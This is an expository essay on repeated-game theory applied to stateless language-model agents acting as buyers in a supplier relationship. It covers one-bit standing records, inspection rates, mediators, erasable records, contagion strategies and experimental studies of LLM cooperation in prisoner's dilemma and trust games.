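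The choices models make without written reasoning give some evidence of a default. With no history, the seven models cooperated in 87–100% of their prisoner's dilemma choices when they answered straight away, far more than when they reasoned first. Gemma's rate fell from 99.9% without reasoning to 2.7% with it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues similarly found that, against the opponent that always cooperated, their model's probability of defecting rose from 27% before it reasoned to 83% afterwards. The tendency to cooperate did not extend to the trust game, where, again with no history and no reasoning, none of the seven models cooperated more than 9.8% of the time.

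The last round of a game of known length gives another clue, because no later round can reward cooperation. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in round 10, while Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate fell from above 54% in round 9 to zero. Affonso thinks this suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as an end in itself and the Gemini models use it as a means, but allows that the Claude models may just not be reasoning backwards from the last round. The strongest models played each opponent only once per game, so the individual figures are imprecise.

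A few words in the prompt may override a model's default behavior. In *NetworkGames*, agents with assigned personalities cooperated about half the time even without a history, but agents in a separate run without assigned personalities cooperated only 7.4% of the time. Agents with "feeling" personality types cooperated more than those with "thinking" types.

A more direct test would keep the history hidden and change only what the model is told about the other player's records. If told that nobody will ever see its action, a model that cooperates by default should cooperate just as often, while one that cooperates only because it expects later reward or punishment should stop.

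## How little history lets a model punish again

One bit of history is enough to restore the buyer's threat. Suppose the manufacturer's software adds one line to every prompt, either "supplier in good standing" or "supplier in bad standing". The standing starts as good, turns bad after the first delivery that fails inspection, and stays bad. The supplier can see the line too. The model pays in full when the standing is good and withholds payment when it is bad.

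The line and the policy together reproduce the trigger strategy, so honesty is again worthwhile at any discount factor of one half or more. No instance remembers anything, because the software holds the memory and each instance only reads the line and acts on it. The model is no longer strictly stateless, but its prompt depends on the past as little as possible.

The software can also do the counting that shorter punishments require. If the standing stays bad for n weeks after an offence, cheating gains the supplier 2 at once and costs it 2 in each of those weeks. The supplier is therefore honest when

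δ + δ² + … + δⁿ ≥ 1.

One week of punishment is never enough, since δ is below 1. Two weeks are enough if δ is at least 0.62, and three weeks if it is at least 0.54. The instances follow the same simple policy in every case.

The inspections can miss most bad deliveries and still deter cheating. If they catch a bad delivery with probability d and the punishment is permanent, the supplier gains 2 by cheating but faces an expected loss of d × 2δ/(1 − δ). The supplier does at least as well by staying honest when d is at least (1 − δ)/δ, so with δ at 0.9 the manufacturer needs to catch only one bad delivery in nine. False alarms do more harm than missed bad deliveries because they end trade with an honest supplier, just as errors in the supplier's log did with an honest buyer.

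### One-bit records among strangers

A one-bit record can also work between people who never meet again. *Honesty, Stigma, and Cooperation in an Overlapping-Generations Game* (Li and Lukyanov, 2025) describes a game in which each person has two partners, one as a junior and one as a senior. A junior who defects against a cooperating senior gets a stigma, which only the junior's next partner sees. Some people are honest and cooperate with anyone whose record is clear. The others are strategic and differ in how much they lose by cooperating with a defector.

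Strategic seniors always defect, since they have no later partner, but strategic juniors may cooperate to keep a clear record. Suppose mutual cooperation gives each player 1, mutual defection gives each 0, and lone defection gives the defector 3. If at most two thirds of people are honest, an equilibrium exists in which no strategic junior cooperates. If at least half are honest, an equilibrium exists in which every strategic junior cooperates with partners whose records are clear. Between one half and two thirds, both equilibria exist, so the same record can go with either outcome. Expectations matter in the parts deal too, because the supplier will cheat if it believes that the model ignores the line. The manufacturer therefore has to make both the policy and the standing known.

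When many buyers and suppliers deal with one another, the software must also distinguish cheating from punishment. If it marked down everyone who defected, it would mark down a buyer for withholding payment from a cheat. A rule called standing avoids this. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to prove that reputation can support cooperation. In that proof, a player's label turns from good to bad only if the player fails to cooperate when all its partners are in good standing. Players then cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones.

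Clark and colleagues object that standing takes too much information to compute. To judge a player, one must know whether its partners were in good standing, which depends on how they treated their own partners, and so on. An image score is simpler, because it improves whenever a player helps someone. But a partner's image doesn't affect a player's own future, so a player will help partners with good images and refuse the rest only if it is exactly indifferent between helping and not helping.

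The endless chain is a problem for players who must work out the labels from raw histories. A central register can update each label from the players' current labels and latest actions, so it needs to store only one bit per player. *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that when a record can depend on what both players did, equilibria can support any action that leaves players strictly above their security value, while records of only a player's own actions support fewer actions.

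### The blind game

In the extreme case, the players see none of the game's signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove their bound on cooperation by turning any repeated game into such a "blind game". A neutral mediator receives all the signals the players would have received, but does not see the players' actions. At the start of each round, the mediator privately recommends an action to each player. The players remember only their own past actions and the recommendations they got.

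Every equilibrium outcome of the original game is still possible in the blind game, with players following the mediator's recommendations. The mediator can work out what each player would have done under its original strategy, given the signals it would have seen, and recommend that action. Each player has less information than in the original game, so it cannot find any new profitable deviation.

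The blind game can support more cooperation than the original because the mediator sees everyone's signals together. In the two-period game from Wolitzky's lecture, each player dismissed a private sign of defection as noise, so nobody punished it. A mediator can recommend the bad option to both players, and each will choose it because they expect the other to. With Wolitzky's payoffs, a player gains 1 by defecting in the first period and loses 2 in the second if both choose the bad option. The threat therefore deters defection if defecting raises the chance of the bad option by at least one half.

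A stateless model has less information than a player in the blind game, since it does not retain its own actions or earlier recommendations. But it needs only the current recommendation to follow it, and lacking the rest only removes some ways to deviate. The buyer in the parts deal has two actions, so a recommendation to it is a single bit. If a mediator keeps the history and draws any random numbers, one bit a week is enough for the model to play its part in any equilibrium of the repeated deal.

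Recommendations have this power only because the game is repeated. Tewolde and colleagues note that a mediator's recommendation changes nothing in a single prisoner's dilemma, since defection is still the better action. In the repeated deal, next week's recommendation can depend on this week's delivery.

The players have to trust the mediator a good deal. It must see the deliveries accurately and apply the rule that both sides expect. In games like matching pennies it must also keep its recommendations secret, because an opponent who saw them would win every round. The model can't check any of this, since an instance told to withhold payment can't tell whether the supplier cheated.

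If the supplier controlled the mediator, it could ship cheap parts forever while the mediator recommended full payment every week, leaving the manufacturer with a payoff of 0. The manufacturer then faces the same choice as when it doubts a supplier's commitment, and it should follow the recommendations if the chance that the mediator is honest exceeds about 38%. The supplier also needs some assurance, because a manufacturer that controlled the mediator could fake a failed inspection to get one delivery of good parts at a reduced price.

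### When looking costs something

Inspecting the parts takes work, and querying a log takes time and money. *Repeated Games with Observation Costs* (Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi, 2003) shows that even a tiny observation cost can undo cooperation. In its model, each player decides at the end of a round whether to pay to see exactly what the others did, and nobody can tell whether anyone else has looked. Players also don't learn their own payoffs until the whole game ends, like a purchasing instance that finishes before anyone has used the parts.

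If both players follow the trigger strategy, each is sure that the other has cooperated. Looking would lower a player's payoff without revealing anything new, so neither looks. But then neither would notice a defection, so both defect. Miyagawa and colleagues find that in every equilibrium without randomisation, the players never look, and they play an equilibrium of the stage game in every round.

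The solution is to make the other player's behaviour slightly unpredictable. Players nearly always cooperate, but occasionally one deliberately makes a small deviation. This starts a punishment just long enough to cancel the gain, so the player is indifferent between deviating and cooperating. A large deviation leads to permanent punishment. The small deviations make looking worthwhile, because a player who doesn't look won't know whether to cooperate or punish in the next round. Once a punishment has started, nobody needs to look, since a public random draw determines when it ends.

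If players are patient and looking lowers their payoffs only slightly, this method comes close to full cooperation in several classes of games, including a variant of the prisoner's dilemma. It doesn't carry over directly to the parts deal, where the only way to deviate is to defect and defection is also the punishment. A player who hadn't looked could defect in the next round, and that would be the right move whether or not the other player had defected. The small deviation has to be something other than defection, such as delivering a day late.

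The manufacturer could instead randomise the inspections, if it can commit to them. With δ at 0.9, inspecting one delivery in nine is enough, provided that the supplier can't predict which one and each inspection is accurate. But after a year without a bad delivery, the purchasing manager will be tempted to cancel the inspections, and a supplier who expects this has less reason to be honest. Miyagawa and colleagues point out that this problem largely disappears if players can see whether others have looked, because they can then punish a failure to look as well as a defection. Proof of each inspection would let the supplier punish the manufacturer for skipping one.

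The model also shouldn't decide whether to check the log. If an instance can query the log but is told to keep costs down, it may skip the query whenever it expects a good record. Other instances will tend to reason the same way, so the supplier would face a model that never checks. Software can avoid this by putting the supplier's standing into every prompt.

### When the counterpart controls the record

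A supplier who provides its own record might leave things out. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei 2024), players meet a new partner each round and can erase the record of what they just did. Each partner sees what is left of a player's record, but not how many rounds that player has played. Pei proves that players who stay in the game long enough will almost never cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, however patient they are.

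A player can always keep its current record by erasing the latest entry, so its prospects never get worse. It will cooperate only if doing so improves them, and they can improve only so far. In the parts deal with δ at 0.9, the supplier's prospects are worth at least 10, the value of receiving its security payoff every week, and at most 50, the value of always cheating a buyer who always pays. Honesty towards a buyer who pays in full earns the supplier 2 less that week than cheating would, so it must raise the value of the supplier's position next week by at least 2/0.9, or about 2.2. The range of 40 allows at most 18 such increases, so a supplier who can freely erase bad deliveries will make no more than 18 honest ones to a buyer who pays in full, however long the relationship lasts.

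Players with intermediate lifespans can sustain some cooperation if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does in the parts deal. In Pei's example, juniors cooperate with seniors, while seniors, who have cooperated at least once, defect against everyone. When players can't erase their records, cooperation requires the opposite. *Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2018) shows that cooperation can survive when players see only a few of a partner's past actions, but according to Pei, such results depend on defection gaining more against a defector than against a cooperator.

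*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) studies a market where honest firms always provide high quality and never erase anything, while opportunistic firms choose their quality and can erase records cheaply. It finds that even if most firms are honest, an opportunistic firm with a long expected life earns little more than its security value overall. Customers expect honest firms to have long records, so they distrust short ones. An opportunistic firm can win their trust by building up a long good record, but this takes so long that the firm gains little overall.

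Both of Pei's models assume that nobody can tell how many entries are missing. The manufacturer knows how many orders it has placed, so its software can compare that number with the number of inspection results and treat any missing result as a failed inspection. The supplier then gains nothing by deleting an entry. If the supplier could also delete the order count, the problem would return. Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2019) likewise find in *Robust Cooperation with First-Order Information* that players who can erase their records cannot sustain cooperation in any equilibrium where they strictly prefer their actions.

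Deleting entries from the history has affected language models less in experiments than theory might suggest. In *Strategic Amnesia in LLM Agents playing the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), Monoli, Sciangula and colleagues had four models play 20 rounds against a program that always defected. In some runs, they deleted the program's defections from the history after 14 rounds. Cooperation fell from 26.9% to 21.9% in those runs, and by about as much (from 25.2% to 19.8%) in runs with no deletions.

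Monoli and colleagues conclude that erasing the evidence doesn't restore cooperation, but the results are too noisy to be sure. Among models that could see the history, cooperation fell by 4 points with the deletions and by 10 without them. The deletions could not have affected models that saw no history, yet their cooperation fell by 6 points with the deletions and by 1 without them. In half the runs, the models also wrote reflections on the game, which stayed in the prompt after the deletions.

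Invented rounds of cooperation greatly increased cooperation in the experiments by Liu and colleagues, so these results don't show that models resist tampering. A manufacturer should therefore take the supplier's standing from a source the supplier can't alter, rather than from the supplier's messages.

### Passing on a punishment

In a large market where nobody can recognise anyone else, software can't attach a label to each supplier. As Wolitzky explains, the economist Michihiro Kandori showed in 1992 that cooperation is possible even then. Players meet a random partner each round and see only what happens in their own matches. Each cooperates until somebody defects against them, and then defects against everyone. These are called contagion strategies because one defection spreads through the population until it reaches the player who started it.

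In a population of fixed size, the prospect of this collapse deters sufficiently patient players from defecting first. Defection spreads almost exponentially, so the threat can work in quite large populations. But if the population grows while patience stays the same, defection eventually takes too long to get back to the first defector to deter them. A patient player who sees an early defection may also prefer to keep cooperating for a while to slow the spread, so the threat is not fully credible.

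Stateless players can't pass the contagion on. Monday's instance may see the supplier cheat, but next Monday's instance treats its new partner as if nothing had happened. If every player is stateless, a defection hurts one partner once and has no further effect.

Now suppose that a share m of the players remember, while the rest are stateless and always cooperate. At first, the number of defectors grows by a factor of about 1 + m each round. Going from one defector to a hundred takes about 7 rounds if everyone remembers and 12 if half do. Even after the infection has reached every player who can catch it, the stateless players go on cooperating. With the payoffs of the parts deal, a player who keeps defecting then averages

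5(1 − m) + 1 × m = 5 − 4m,

which is more than the 3 from mutual cooperation if m is below one half. So unless at least half the players remember, contagion cannot deter even the most patient cheat.

A firm's software could store the missing bit for its model by recording whether anyone has ever cheated the firm. All the model's instances would then defect after a single offence, which would spread the punishment quickly but also punish every honest supplier. If the software can tell suppliers apart, it can keep a separate record for each one so that the model punishes only the culprit.

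### Repetition, reputation, mediation and contracts

Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of getting language models to cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The models were told to maximise their own points in a prisoner's dilemma, a traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game.

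Under repetition, the same players met again and saw the last three rounds, with an 80% chance that the game would continue. Under reputation, partners changed every round and each model saw its partners' recent games. In one version, it also saw the recent games of those partners' earlier partners. Under mediation, a model could let a mediator choose its action by a publicly known rule. Under contracts, players could agree to pay one another amounts that depended on their actions. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

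The table gives the average payoff on a scale where 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. For the last column, Tewolde and colleagues simulated a population in which better-scoring models became more common.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | All four games | All four games, after selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 77% | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partners' games only | 41% | 32% | not calculated |
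| Reputation, with earlier partners' games | 36% | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 83% | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 84% | 80% | 100% |

The two arrangements that did best, mediation and contracts, don't need any history. In the parts deal, a contract could make each side pay the other 3 whenever the other cooperates. A player would then get 3 by cooperating, whatever the other side does. Defecting would get 2 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Cooperation is therefore the better action in a single round, so a stateless buyer and a selfish supplier would both choose it. But someone would have to verify the deliveries and collect the payments. A mediator would need even more power, because it would have to control what the supplier ships.

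More history did not help the models. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition worked about equally well whether they saw two, three or four past rounds, while reputation tended to work better with fewer rounds. Also showing the models the games of earlier partners lowered payoffs, although players need that information to work out who is in good standing. If software worked out each player's standing and gave the models a label, they would not have to do this themselves.

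It is less clear whether models would respond to such a label as intended. Under reputation, they defected 80–100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round, so they might well punish a supplier in bad standing. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no history. Tewolde and colleagues left reputation systems with built-in labels for future work. A manufacturer could test its own model by sending it the same offers with the supplier's standing set to good and then to bad, and comparing how often it pays in full.
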